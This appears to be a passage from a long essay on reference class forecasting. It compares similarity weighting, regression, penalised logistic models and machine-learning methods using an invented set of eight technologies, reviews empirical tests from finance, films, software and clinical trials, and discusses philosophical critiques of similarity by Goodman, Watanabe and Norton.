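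Forecasters who can check their predictions about many people have another way to settle such disputes. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* shows that if two models' predictions differ for a large share of a population, forecasters can use data on those people to prove at least one model wrong and improve it. The predictions of two equally well-justified models therefore can't keep differing for so many people. The result doesn't extend to a forecast about one individual, so it doesn't help with T, which is a single technology.

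### When a straight line separates the outcomes

Logistic regression removes the impossible forecasts of 103 and −32 per cent. It applies the straight line to the logarithm of the odds instead of to the probability. The odds are the probability p of the outcome divided by the probability that it does not occur, so a 75 per cent chance has odds of 3. The model is

ln[p / (1 − p)] = a + b × concentration + c × military value.

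The right-hand side can take any value, and p always stays between 0 and 1. The usual method, maximum likelihood, chooses the a, b and c that maximize L, the probability of the outcomes that occurred.

For the eight technologies, no such maximum exists. Take concentration minus half of military value. The three technologies that came under a limit score 5 or more on this combination, and the five that did not score 2.5 or less. A straight line on a graph of the two features therefore separates the two groups perfectly. Now try the model

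ln[p / (1 − p)] = s × (concentration − ½ × military value − 3.75).

With s = 1, the forecast is 78 per cent for technology A and 22 per cent for C. With s = 4, the forecasts are 99.3 and 0.7 per cent. For both technologies, the outcome with the higher forecast probability occurred, so increasing s always improves the fit and no finite value fits best. T has the same score as C, 2.5, so its forecast falls towards zero as s increases.

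Another line also separates the groups but gives the opposite forecast. It scores each case as concentration minus 0.6 times military value, with the border at 1.7. T scores 1.8, which puts it on the side of the limits, and making this model's slope steeper moves the forecast for T towards 100 per cent. Both models can fit the record arbitrarily closely.

Statisticians call this situation separation. It arises in small datasets or those with unbalanced outcomes (Šinkovec, Geroldinger and Heinze, 2019, *Bring More Data!*). In one set of simulations, *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024) found complete separation in 18 per cent of datasets with 49 cases, 3.4 per cent of those with 98, and none with 490. Software may not report the problem. According to *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, programs typically return very large or very small coefficients that are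 rather arbitrary and depend on settings such as when the program stops searching.

With only eight cases, perfect separation is weak evidence that concentration and military value explain all the outcomes. There are 256 ways to assign yes or no to eight technologies, and for points placed like these, a straight line separates 58 of them, including the two in which all the outcomes are the same. Coin tosses would therefore produce separation about 23 per cent of the time. The Akaike criterion does not reveal this weakness. As s grows, the logistic model's score falls towards 6, which is better than any score in the table above, even though the model does not determine a forecast for T.

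The standard remedy is a penalty on extreme fits. David Firth proposed one in 1993, originally to reduce the bias of logistic estimates in small samples. His method adds to the logarithm of L a term that falls without limit as the forecasts for the past cases all approach 0 or 100 per cent, so infinite slopes no longer give the best fit. For the eight technologies, it gives finite slopes. Each point of concentration roughly doubles the odds of a limit, each point of military value cuts them by a little over a third, and the forecast for T is 30 per cent.

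Firth's penalty also pulls forecasts towards 50 per cent, which is a drawback when the outcome is rare. Here it raises the average forecast for the eight past cases from 37.5 to 39 per cent. *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) describes a correction that keeps Firth's slopes but changes the intercept until the average forecast equals the observed rate. With this correction, the forecast for T is 27 per cent. *Performance of Firth-and logF-type penalized methods in risk prediction* recommends a different penalty, log-F, which does not penalise the intercept, so it does not need this correction.

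Any penalty adds an assumption that doesn't come from the record, usually that very strong effects are unlikely. That assumption is reasonable for treaties, and it plays the same role in regression as Laplace's imaginary cases do in a simple count. But with eight cases it accounts for much of the answer, so a forecaster should say which penalty they used.

### The weights behind a regression forecast

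A least-squares forecast is also a weighted average of past outcomes, though its formula hides the fact. With one feature x, the slope is

b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)yᵢ / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²,

where x̄ is the average of the feature and yᵢ is the outcome of case i. The forecast for the target is the average outcome plus b times the target's distance from the average, x_T − x̄. Putting the slope into that expression and collecting everything that multiplies yᵢ gives the implied weight of case i:

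wᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)(x_T − x̄) / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)².

If the feature is membership of a class and the target is a member, this formula gives every other member an equal weight and non-members zero. For example, if the feature is a concentration of at least 5, A, B, C and D each get 0.25. If the feature is the concentration score itself, the weights are less intuitive. D has the same concentration as T and gets 0.14, while A, three points away, gets 0.19. Cases far from the average on the same side as the target get more weight because they have more leverage on the slope of the line.

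Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta (2021), in *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference*, give the general version for many features, which replaces the sum of squares with a matrix. For target T it reduces to

wᵢ = 0.125 + 0.0100 × (concentration − 5) + 0.0250 × (military value − 5.25).

This gives A a weight of 0.23, C a weight of 0.24 and H a weight of 0.004. The weights of the three technologies that came under a limit add up to 0.386, so the forecast is 39 per cent.

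Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta study regression as a way to estimate treatment effects, but the properties they prove are just as useful to a forecaster. The regression weights add up to 1, and the weighted averages of the features equal the target's scores. The regression in effect builds a blend of past technologies with a concentration of exactly 6 and a military value of exactly 7, while the Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 2 gives averages of 5.8 and 7.4. Among all sets of weights that meet these two conditions, the regression weights have the smallest variance. That gives T an effective sample size of 5.6, compared with 3.9 for the kernel.

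None of these weights depends on the outcomes. A forecaster could therefore publish them before looking up which technologies came under a limit, which would make it harder to adjust the method to get a preferred answer. The weights can be negative when the target is far from the average of the past cases. Logistic regression has no such weights, because its forecast is not a weighted sum of the outcomes.

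### Similarity plus informativeness

Czasonis, Kritzman and Turkington (2023), in *Relevance-Based Prediction*, split the regression weight into parts that are easier to interpret. They define the relevance of a past case as

relevance = similarity + ½ × (informativeness of the past case + informativeness of the target).

Similarity is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance between the past case and the target. Informativeness is the squared Mahalanobis distance between a case and the average of all past cases. The weight on each outcome is 1/N + relevance/(N − 1), where N is the number of past cases.

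To see why this equals regression, take a single feature measured in standard deviations from its average. Let the past case be at a and the target at b. Relevance is

−½(a − b)² + ½(a² + b²) = ab,

because the squares cancel and leave only the product. A weight of 1/N + ab/(N − 1) is the implied weight of the last section written in standard deviations. With several features, the same cancellation works with matrices. The table gives the parts for T, whose own informativeness is 0.38, and puts the regression weights next to those from the Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 2.

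| Technology | Binding limit | Similarity to T | Informativeness | Relevance | Regression weight | Kernel weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | −0.53 | 2.20 | 0.76 | 0.234 | 0.167 |
| B | yes | −1.45 | 2.15 | −0.18 | 0.099 | 0.048 |
| C | no | −0.24 | 1.69 | 0.80 | 0.239 | 0.311 |
| D | yes | −1.48 | 1.58 | −0.50 | 0.054 | 0.026 |
| E | no | −0.25 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.159 | 0.353 |
| F | no | −1.13 | 0.81 | −0.53 | 0.049 | 0.026 |
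| G | no | −1.19 | 2.54 | 0.27 | 0.164 | 0.069 |
| H | no | −2.25 | 2.43 | −0.85 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

The two methods weight E and G very differently. E is much more like T than G is, so the kernel gives E five times the weight of G. The regression gives G slightly more weight than E, because G is an unusual technology and E is an ordinary one.

Czasonis and colleagues argue that this preference for unusual cases is "theoretically justified", and that kernel weights are arbitrary by comparison. They reason from information theory that rarer observations carry more information, and that under a normal distribution a case's rarity depends on its Mahalanobis distance from the average. The algebra is correct, but the justification seems weaker than they suggest. G is informative about T only if the straight line that fits technologies with a concentration of 2 also fits those with a concentration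 of 6. If limits become possible only above some threshold of concentration, G is a poor guide to T, however rare G is.

Their method goes beyond ordinary regression by dropping the less relevant cases. For each target, it tries several cut-offs and sets of features and chooses the combination in which the weights correlate best with past outcomes. A later version, in *Prediction with Incomplete Information* (Czasonis, Kritzman and Turkington, 2025), averages over the combinations instead of choosing one. For T, dropping the four technologies with negative relevance changes the forecast only from 39 to 37 per cent. Czasonis and Turkington work at State Street Associates, which supplies research to institutional investors, and Kritzman runs Windham Capital Management, an investment firm. Their jobs don't cast doubt on the algebra, but they do make it important to test independently their claim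 that the method improves on machine learning.

### Between one line and the nearest cases

Local regression combines similarity weighting with regression. The forecaster gives each past case a kernel weight and then fits a straight line, weighting errors on nearby cases most heavily. With a Gaussian kernel and a bandwidth of 2, the local line gives T 32 per cent, between the 24 per cent from the kernel average and the 39 per cent from the single line through all the cases. The local line also corrects for the slight mismatch between the kernel-weighted average of past cases' scores and T's own scores. As the bandwidth grows, local regression approaches ordinary regression, so the forecaster can use the bandwidth to choose how far from T the straight line has to hold.

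Decision trees return to classes with borders but use the past outcomes to set those borders. A tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and its forecast is the average outcome of the past cases in the target's group. On the eight technologies, the first question would be whether concentration is at least 5, and the second, for those that pass, whether military value is below 8.5. Those two questions classify every past case correctly. They put T with A, B and D, which all came under a limit, so the forecast is 100 per cent, which is a clear case of overfitting.

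A random forest reduces the problem by growing many trees on different subsets of the data and averaging their forecasts. The result is again a weighted average of past outcomes, with more weight on cases that share a group with the new case in more of the trees. This is a nearest-neighbour method that learns from the data how much each feature should count towards nearness. Its groups cover a wide range of values on features that make little difference to the outcome and a narrow range on those that matter. Eight cases are far too few to learn those ranges.

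Buchholz makes a bolder claim for deep neural networks, which pass the features through many layers of adjustable weights. He argues that Cheng's and Franklin's methods both fail when a great many features matter, because keeping them all leads to overfitting and dropping some loses relevant information. Some deep networks can fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well, which he compares to using a reference class that is both very narrow and reliable. He limits the claim to certain settings with very large datasets, such as image collections. Records of major technologies have many possible features but very few cases, so his argument gives little support for using deep networks on them.

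Pretrained tabular models are a more promising option for small records. The best known is TabPFN, a neural network that its developers trained on millions of artificial tables, each generated from a different made-up relationship between features and outcomes. The user supplies a table of past cases and the target's features, and the network returns a forecast without further training. The patterns it learned from the artificial tables help compensate for a small record, much as Firth's penalty does with a single formula. With only eight rows, its forecast for T would depend heavily on which artificial tables the developers chose to generate, and that choice is much harder to inspect than a slope or a bandwidth.

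## Do these methods forecast better than fixed classes or expert analogies?

Researchers have tested similarity weighting, nearest neighbours and regression on films, software projects, company accounts, clinical trials and political crises. Choosing past cases for their similarity to the target has usually produced better forecasts than using a fixed class, though sometimes by only a few per cent. Similarity methods and regression are closer in accuracy, and which one forecasts better varies by field. Most of the strong evidence comes from fields with thousands of past cases, so it is less useful to a forecaster who has only a few dozen.

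### A few familiar analogies

Executives often forecast by recalling one or two past cases that resemble the new one. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, tested this habit on private-equity investment decisions. They found that a reference class of analogies performed better than a few analogies the decision maker already knew.

McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes an exercise of the same kind. A group at a private-equity company forecast the return on a current investment by tracing its path from beginning to end, and the median answer was about 50 per cent. The group then compared the investment with categories of similar ones, and found that its forecast was more than double the return on the closest category. This doesn't show which figure was right, because the investment was still under way and may have been exceptional.

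The article also reports that the head of a major film studio usually forecast a film's revenue from one earlier film, and had never used more than two. Some simple algebra shows how much accuracy this habit can cost. Suppose that the revenues of similar films vary independently around a common average, with variance σ². A forecast copied from one past film has an expected squared error of 2σ², because both that film and the new one depart from the average. A forecast from the average of n films has an expected squared error of

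σ²(1 + 1/n).

Using ten films instead of one cuts the expected squared error by 45 per cent, but going from ten to a hundred cuts the remaining error by only 8 per cent, and the extra films will probably be less similar. Most of the benefit of a reference class therefore comes from the first few cases added to the one that came to mind.

McKinsey Quarterly claims a larger benefit, saying that the correct reference class can reduce estimation errors by 70 per cent. Averaging alone can't achieve that, because even with unlimited films it only halves the squared error, which reduces the typical error by about 29 per cent. The rest would have to come from correcting a bias such as optimism or finding better comparisons.

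Experts can forecast more accurately from their own analogies if they follow a procedure. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Unaided experts were right 32 per cent of the time, little better than chance. For the structured forecasts, experts listed analogies, rated how similar each was to the target conflict, and matched its outcome to one of the target's possible outcomes. An administrator then derived a forecast from their answers. These forecasts were right 46 per cent of the time, rising to 60 per cent among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

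Those are large improvements, but eight conflicts are a small sample, even with many experts forecasting each one, because forecasts of the same conflict tend to be right or wrong together. The procedure also relies on the experts to choose the cases and judge how similar they are to the conflict being forecast.

### Similarity against regression for films and software

Lovallo and colleagues also tested forecasts of film revenues. They introduced similarity-based forecasting, which combines reference class forecasting with case-based decision making, and it produced better forecasts than regression models.

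Later work on films suggests a reason. In *The Bigger Picture*, Lehrer and Xie (2022) forecast box-office revenue from film characteristics and social media data. Methods based on decision trees greatly outperformed traditional regression, as did support vector regression, which can use a kernel to fit curved relationships. Combining these methods with conventional regression improved the forecasts further. Lehrer and Xie used simulations to trace the gains to differences between films in how much each feature matters. For example, the volume of comment on Twitter might affect the revenue of an action blockbuster and an art-house drama quite differently. A simple linear regression gives each feature the same effect on every film, while a forecast from similar films can let the effect vary. Regression's weakness in these tests may therefore come from its linearity rather than its use of features.

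The evidence from software projects is more mixed. In 1997, Martin Shepperd and Chris Schofield estimated the effort projects would take by finding the most similar completed ones. They used nine industrial datasets with 275 projects in total, and analogy beat stepwise regression, which adds or drops features one at a time, on all nine. But in 2005, Carolyn Mair and Shepperd reviewed 20 studies comparing the two approaches and found about as much evidence against analogy as for it. About a quarter of the studies were inconclusive.

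The small size of the datasets probably explains some of this inconsistency. The nine from 1997 averaged about 31 projects each, so one or two unusual projects can decide which method has the lower average error. The studies also used different features, numbers of neighbours and error measures, and any of these could change which method did best.

### Sales growth at 21,808 companies

Company accounts allow much larger tests. Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2021), in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, used records of 21,808 US companies from 1950 to 2019. For each company, they found past records close to it on one feature and used the growth that followed those records to forecast the whole range of possible outcomes. This is a form of nearest neighbours, with k set at 1 to 5 per cent of the available records.

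They compared it with two kinds of fixed class. One grouped companies by industry, as analysts commonly do. The other, devised by Michael Mauboussin and Dan Callahan of Credit Suisse, sorts companies by sales into ten equal groups and adds an eleventh for the largest 1 per cent.

Theising and colleagues tested whether the forecasts were calibrated, meaning that outcomes occur as often as the forecasts imply. If they are, a tenth of companies should end up in the bottom tenth of their own forecast distributions, and half should end up below the median. The researchers checked nine such points and added up the differences between the actual and expected shares.

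The best single feature was the change in operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of sales) over the previous several years. The authors suggest that a rising margin reflects a stronger market position. Industry classes gave the worst forecasts at one, three and five years ahead. Size groups did about as well as neighbours matched on sales, which suggests that the choice of feature mattered more than whether companies were sorted into fixed groups or matched to neighbours.

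*Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (Theising, 2024) extended the method to several features, using the same data. One version matched companies with similar ranks on each feature. Another first used principal component analysis to replace overlapping features with a few combinations that capture most of their variation. The table gives the average miss across the nine points, in percentage points, for the best version of each method.

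| How the forecaster chose past companies | One year ahead | Three years ahead | Five years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar on a few combinations of features | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Similar on several separate features | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Similar on one feature | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| All companies | 0.50 | 1.03 | 1.59 |
| Same size group | 0.57 | 1.14 | 1.78 |
| Same industry | 0.73 | 1.58 | 2.37 |

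The similarity methods forecast best at every horizon, and using several features works better than using one. But the class of all companies also forecasts better than the size and industry classes, which is odd if companies of similar size or in the same industry are more relevant comparisons.

This may be because calibration does not measure how much a forecast distinguishes one company from another. Suppose half of all companies are certain to grow by 20 per cent and the rest are certain to shrink by 20 per cent. A forecaster who gives every company a 50 per cent chance of each outcome is perfectly calibrated, even without knowing anything about the individual companies. Theising acknowledges that the test ignores sharpness, which is how narrow the forecasts are. Measures of both calibration and sharpness require every method to forecast the same set of cases, and too many companies had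 missing data for that.

This limitation also affects one of the more surprising results, that the best versions mostly chose companies that resembled the target on at least one feature or combination of features rather than on all of them. Theising takes this as support for the outside view over a narrow focus on what makes a case unique. Another possible explanation is that a looser rule produces a more varied class, which is closer to the class of all companies and so tends to do well on calibration.

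The comparison also favours the similarity methods because they had far more versions to choose from. Theising tried more than 67,000 combinations of features and settings at each horizon, compared with four for the class of all companies, four for the size groups and eight for the industries. Each forecast used only earlier data, but Theising needed the full results to choose the best version. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the ranking was much the same at each horizon in the table, but the winning margins are probably still too large.

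Adding features did not always help. When Theising combined all the current features with past growth and past margin changes, without condensing them first, the misses were 1.7 to 3.7 times as large as those of the best single feature. Well-chosen features sometimes made up for a shorter record. Two stock market measures with five years of past cases gave almost the same calibration one year ahead as the best single feature, which needed 36 years of data.

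Theising and colleagues also compared their forecasts for two companies with those of professional analysts. For 3M, 15 analysts expected sales growth in 2019 of between −2.4 and 3.3 per cent, slightly below the middle of the distribution for similar companies. For Amazon, 43 analysts expected between 13.9 and 22.8 per cent, which was higher than about 77 to 88 per cent of the outcomes for similar companies. Theising and colleagues advised the Amazon analysts to re-examine their reasons for optimism. Amazon's sales then grew by about 20 per cent. One company is too little evidence to discredit a method that assigned a fair probability to growth of that size, but here the analysts' specific knowledge of Amazon was useful.

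Theising and colleagues criticise Lovallo and colleagues, and Green and Armstrong, for letting people choose the similar cases, because people tend to choose the ones they remember most easily. Using a distance calculated from company accounts avoids that problem. But every company in the class still has equal weight, so these tests show the advantage of centring a class on the target, not whether gradual weights would do better still.

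### Company earnings

The clearest comparison with regression comes from forecasts of company earnings. In *Forecasting Earnings Using k-Nearest Neighbors*, Easton, Kapons and colleagues (2021) matched each company to the 90 others whose earnings had followed the most similar path over two years. They divided earnings by market value to make large and small companies comparable. The forecast was the median of the neighbours' scaled earnings in the following year, multiplied by the company's own market value.

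Easton and colleagues chose the two-year history and the 90 neighbours using data that ended in 1995, then tested the method on 62,710 forecasts for 1998 to 2018. This is a stronger design than choosing the settings that did best on the test data. The errors in the table are percentages of each company's market value.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Median absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nearest neighbours | 6.80 | 2.56 |
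| Regression on past earnings, fitted separately for each stage of company life | 7.00 | 2.95 |
| Regression on six features | 7.14 | 3.07 |
| Regression on past earnings, all companies together | 7.15 | 3.04 |
| Regression on past earnings, fitted separately for each industry | 7.15 | 3.07 |
| Same earnings as last year | 7.28 | 2.65 |
| Fixed groups by earnings and size | 7.32 | 2.84 |

Nearest neighbours had the lowest error on both measures. Their mean error was 7 per cent lower than that of the fixed groups and 3 per cent lower than that of the best regression, a modest gain but useful to an investor. Assuming no change gave a lower median error than any of the regressions.

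The fixed-group method sorts companies into 30 groups by past earnings and size, draws 50 companies at random from the target's group, and applies their median growth rate to the target's own earnings. It differs from nearest neighbours in more than its fixed group boundaries, so some of the 7 per cent may come from the other differences.

Nearest neighbours' advantage over the life-stage regression also shrank over longer forecasts, from 0.20 points one year ahead to 0.09 points three years ahead.

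An analyst would probably have chosen different comparisons. On average, only 16 per cent of the neighbours came from the target's own industry, even though companies were sorted into just 12 broad industries. The typical neighbour's record was more than five years old, and neighbours often differed greatly from the target in size. Similarity in recent earnings was what mattered, and a class based on industry would have excluded most of the companies used in the forecast.

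Having more companies with roughly the right earnings history helped the forecasts more than having more detail about each company. Easton and colleagues expected that extra features might make the matches worse, because a company that is close on one feature is often far away on another. Adding accruals, the part of earnings that has not yet become cash, left the mean error at 6.80, but adding total assets and dividends as well raised it to 6.94. Replacing earnings with profit margin and the ratio of sales to assets raised it to 8.10, and adding sales growth and debt to those two raised it to 8.85. Longer earnings histories also made the forecasts worse.

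When the neighbours' later earnings were widely spread, the forecast tended to have a larger error, and the nearest-neighbour method lost some of its advantage over regression. A forecaster can see that spread before the new case's outcome is known, and can check for it with any similarity method by looking at the outcomes behind the average.

### Cancer trials

Clinical trials allow these methods to be compared with experts on yes-or-no questions. In *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?*, 137 cancer specialists each forecast whether five trials in their own field would meet their main goal. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the trial met its goal and 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better.

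| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Random guesses | 0.33 |
| Individual oncologists, on average | 0.29 |
| Always 50 per cent | 0.25 |
| Oncologists' forecasts combined | 0.25 |
| Algorithm trained on base rates | 0.19 |

The oncologists' average forecast was 34 per cent, close to the 40 per cent of trials that succeeded, but they were much worse at telling which trials would succeed. Giving every trial a 40 per cent chance would have scored 0.24, so the algorithm, which scored 0.19, must have separated likely successes from likely failures.

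There were few trials, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the combined forecasts (0.16 to 0.36) includes the algorithm's score. The result is therefore stronger evidence against relying on one oncologist than against asking many.

People might forecast better if they chose the features and left the counting to a computer. A US project described on Grantome, a database of research grants, developed such a method, called human forests. Forecasters build their own reference classes from a database of past trials, see how often the trials in each class succeeded, and use those rates in their forecasts. The researchers then combine the forecasts of many people. In a random forest, an algorithm chooses the classes instead. *Human Forest vs. Random Forest in Time-Sensitive COVID-19 Clinical Trial Prediction* (Atanasov, Joseph and colleagues, 2022) compares the two methods on COVID-19 treatments.

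Both methods in that comparison take the outside view, so it tests whether people or an algorithm should choose the features, not whether base rates are worth using. Human choice can help most when a disease is new, because the algorithm has few relevant outcomes from which to learn which features matter, while people can draw on medical knowledge from outside the database.

Evidence from projects in other industries also favors base rates over forecasts built from a project's particulars. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) used data from real projects to compare reference class forecasting with the most common traditional methods. These included Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model of the project many times with randomly varied inputs, and earned value management, which extrapolates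 from progress so far. Reference class forecasting gave the best forecasts of both cost and time. A fixed class is therefore a respectable method, and a similarity method that improves on it by a few per cent may not always be worth the extra work.

### Which conditions favour each method

Nearest neighbours and kernel weighting need many past cases similar to the target. Easton and colleagues drew their 90 neighbours from roughly 40,000 company records, so even the ninetieth could be very close to the target. With a record of 90 cases, using 90 neighbours would include every case, however different. Using only five would keep the matches close, but earnings vary so widely among similar companies that the forecast would be very noisy.

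When there are few past cases, regression works better than nearest neighbours, provided the relationship it assumes is roughly right. Easton and colleagues found that nearest neighbours outperformed regression by a wider margin for companies making losses, even though the regressions had a separate term for losses. Those companies apparently did not fit the pattern that the regressions assumed.

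Useless features do more harm to a simple distance than to a regression. A rescaled Euclidean distance weights every feature equally, while a regression can give a useless one a slope near zero if there are enough cases to show that it is useless. This probably explains why Easton and colleagues did best with one feature over two years, and why Theising had to condense the features before using many of them.

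Fixed classes work well when the boundary between them marks a real change in how the outcome comes about. The stages of a company's life seem to have such boundaries, since fitting a separate regression for each stage reduced the mean error from 7.15 to 7.00. Fitting one for each industry made no difference. A forecaster who has good reason to expect such a boundary can keep it and use similarity or regression on either side.

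A category was also useful in forecasting political instability. In 2010, Jack Goldstone and colleagues published a regression model that forecast the onset of civil wars and collapses of democracy two years ahead, using data on countries from 1955 to 2003. It used only a few features, including infant mortality and conflict in neighbouring countries, and distinguished the countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable with more than 80 per cent accuracy. The most powerful feature was the type of regime, divided into five categories. A linear scale from autocracy to democracy would have missed much of its effect, because the most fragile regimes were between the two ends: partial democracies with bitter factional conflict.

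### How much of this carries over to rare events

When an outcome is rare, most of a model's warnings can be false even if its accuracy is 80 per cent. Suppose instability begins in 2 per cent of countries over some period, and a model correctly classifies 80 per cent of both the countries that become unstable and those that don't. Of every 1,000 countries, the model would flag 16 of the 20 that become unstable and 196 that remain stable, so only about 1 in 13 of its warnings would be correct. Someone who always predicted stability would be right 98 per cent of the time but would never give a warning. Forecasters of rare events should therefore ask for probabilities and check their calibration rather than rely on the share of correct classifications.

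Rare events also tend to be poorly recorded. In *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock note that algorithms have beaten human judgement in many fields, but they consider geopolitics poorly suited to algorithms because the data are hard to quantify and the reference classes are elusive. People still make most geopolitical forecasts, although algorithms are essential for combining them. Accounting rules make two companies' accounts comparable, but no such rules exist for scoring the military value of a technology or the strength of a treaty.

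Nor can a forecaster settle the matter by repeating these tests on a small record. In the earnings data, the average difference in error between nearest neighbours and the life-stage regression was 0.20 points, but it varied greatly from one forecast to the next, with a standard deviation of 3.02 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an advantage of that size at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a test would need about

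(2.8 × 3.02 / 0.20)² ≈ 1,800

independent forecasts. A record of about ten cases would be enough only if the advantage were around fifteen times as large. Testing both methods on the eight invented technologies would produce a winner, but it would say very little about which method to use for T.

Better records of rare events are often possible, though they will never be very large. McKinsey Quarterly reports that in 2004 Kalev Sepp, a former US special-forces officer, compiled a class of 53 counterinsurgency conflicts, with their strategies and outcomes, in little more than 36 hours. If half of those campaigns had succeeded, the standard error of the base rate would be about 7 percentage points, which is accurate enough to correct a badly overconfident plan. But 53 cases are far too few to show whether a kernel, a regression or a simple count would forecast the next conflict best, so the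 forecaster has to choose between them based largely on beliefs about how such conflicts work.

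## How does the choice of features bring the inside view back in?

Beliefs about how conflicts or treaties work affect a forecast even before the forecaster picks a method, because they influence which features are recorded. Someone has to judge that a technology's military value belongs in the record and that its inventor's nationality does not, and they usually base that judgement on an inside view of what makes governments accept limits. The table shows how much the forecast for target T depends on that judgement.

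| Features used | Gaussian kernel, h = 2 | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Supply concentration only | 49% | 51% |
| Military value only | 28% | 30% |
| Both | 24% | 39% |

Switching between concentration and military value changes the forecast by 21 percentage points, whichever method the forecaster uses. Technology D, which has the same concentration as T and came under a limit, gets 25 per cent of the kernel weight when the only feature is concentration and 1 per cent when it is military value. Using both features in the kernel doesn't put the forecast halfway between the two single-feature forecasts, because E and C, the two technologies close to T on both features, hold two-thirds of the weight and neither came under a limit.

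### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought that calling two things similar conveys almost nothing unless we specify how they are similar. *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (Goodman, 1972) gives the example of three glasses. The first two hold colourless liquid and the third holds bright red liquid, so most people would pair the first two. But the first holds water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water with a drop of vegetable dye, so someone who wants a drink should pair the first with the third.

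In a forecast, the outcome being predicted determines which similarities matter, as thirst does in this example. Two technologies can be alike for forecasting a treaty but quite different for forecasting sales.

Goodman adds that once somebody names the respect in which two things are similar, the word "similar" becomes superfluous. Saying that two technologies are similar in having few producers means only that both have few producers. This undermines the idea that the weights in a similarity-weighted base rate measure some overall resemblance that existed before anyone chose the features. The formula still works, because it needs only a weight for each case, whatever the weights are called.

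Goodman also denies that similarity explains how people predict. He accepts that the future will be like the past, but he can't say in what way. Suppose a scientist's measurements all fall on a straight line. The next one might continue the line, or it might fall on a curve that also passes through every earlier point, and either result would be like the past. The same problem arose with the eight technologies, where two different lines each separated the limited technologies from the rest without error, but T fell on the limited side of only one of them.

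### The ugly duckling theorem

A forecaster cannot avoid choosing respects by counting every property that two things share, because that count does not distinguish similar pairs from dissimilar ones. Satosi Watanabe, a theorist of pattern recognition, proved this in 1969 for predicates, which are descriptions such as "is white". As Blumson states the theorem in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, the number of possible predicates true of both of two distinguishable things is a constant, and it equals the number true of only the first and the number true of only the second. Watanabe named the result after Hans Christian Andersen's story about the ugly duckling, since it would make an ugly duckling and a swan just as similar as two swans.

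For example, technology C scores 7 on concentration and 9 on military value, T scores 6 and 7, and H scores 1 and 2. Most people would say T is much more like C than like H.

| Property | Technologies that have it |
|---|---|
| Concentration of at least 5 | C and T |
| Military value below 8 | T and H |
| An odd concentration score | C and H |
| Any concentration score | C, T and H |
| Concentration of exactly 7 | C |
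| Concentration of exactly 6 | T |
| Concentration of exactly 1 | H |

If descriptions that pick out the same technologies count as one property, these seven are the only properties, because three technologies can form only seven groups. Any two of C, T and H have two properties in common, and each has two that the other lacks. Every pair therefore shares a third of the properties that either one has.

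The same holds for any number of things. Any two of n things appear together in 2ⁿ⁻² groups, because each of the other n − 2 things can be in or out of the group. T and any one of the eight past technologies therefore share 128 of the 511 properties.

It is right to exclude "an odd concentration score" because it is hard to imagine how that could affect a treaty, but this reason relies on a picture of how treaties come about. A general rule for excluding artificial properties is hard to write. Blumson shows that if only the most specific descriptions count as properties, no two different things share any, and everything is equally dissimilar. He instead weights shared properties by how natural or important they are.

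In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) later treated the theorem and Goodman's grue puzzle as examples of one kind of relativity, which comes from logic and language. Grue is a made-up colour that covers green things examined before a certain date and blue things otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds examined after it.

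Goodman considered weighting properties by importance but found it too unstable a basis for philosophy, because importance varies from person to person. At an airport check-in, for example, the pilot cares about the bags' weight, while the passenger cares about their destination. This instability seems less troubling for a forecaster, who can ask which properties matter to a single outcome. Decock and Douven (2011), in *Similarity After Goodman*, use later models of similarity from psychology and cognitive science to argue that his critique contains valuable insights but doesn't justify dismissing the concept. The theorem rules out neutral weights, but some weights may still predict much better than others.

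### Facts that license a comparison

The philosopher of science John Norton thinks no general rule will ever separate good analogies from bad ones, because what makes each good one work is a fact about its own subject. Logic books used to describe analogy with a simple scheme: if two things share one property and the first has a second property, the other has it too. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton observes that this scheme led people to infer mountains on the moon, which exist, and canals on Mars, which don't. Philosophers have tried to repair it with longer and longer lists of conditions.

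Through his telescope, Galileo saw bright points appear in the dark part of the moon, grow, and join the advancing sunlit part, just as peaks on earth catch the dawn before the plains do. He concluded that the moon has mountains. On Norton's reading, his argument depends on the dark patches being shadows cast by straight rays of sunlight, and the comparison with the earth is almost incidental. A head turning beside a lantern would have served as well, since the nose lights up before the rest of the face. Because the patches are shadows, Galileo could use the geometry of triangles to estimate that the highest mountain rose four miles.

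Norton's example from nuclear physics is closer to a forecaster's problem. In the 1930s physicists modelled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid. In a later textbook, John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf listed how a nucleus resembles a drop and how it differs. They then compared the model's predictions with experiments, rather than judging which list was stronger. The model did poorly on the energy levels of excited nuclei but well on the point at which a nucleus becomes unstable and splits. So how well a drop matches a nucleus depends on the outcome being predicted. Similarly, features that forecast limits on a technology might be no use for forecasting how fast it spreads.

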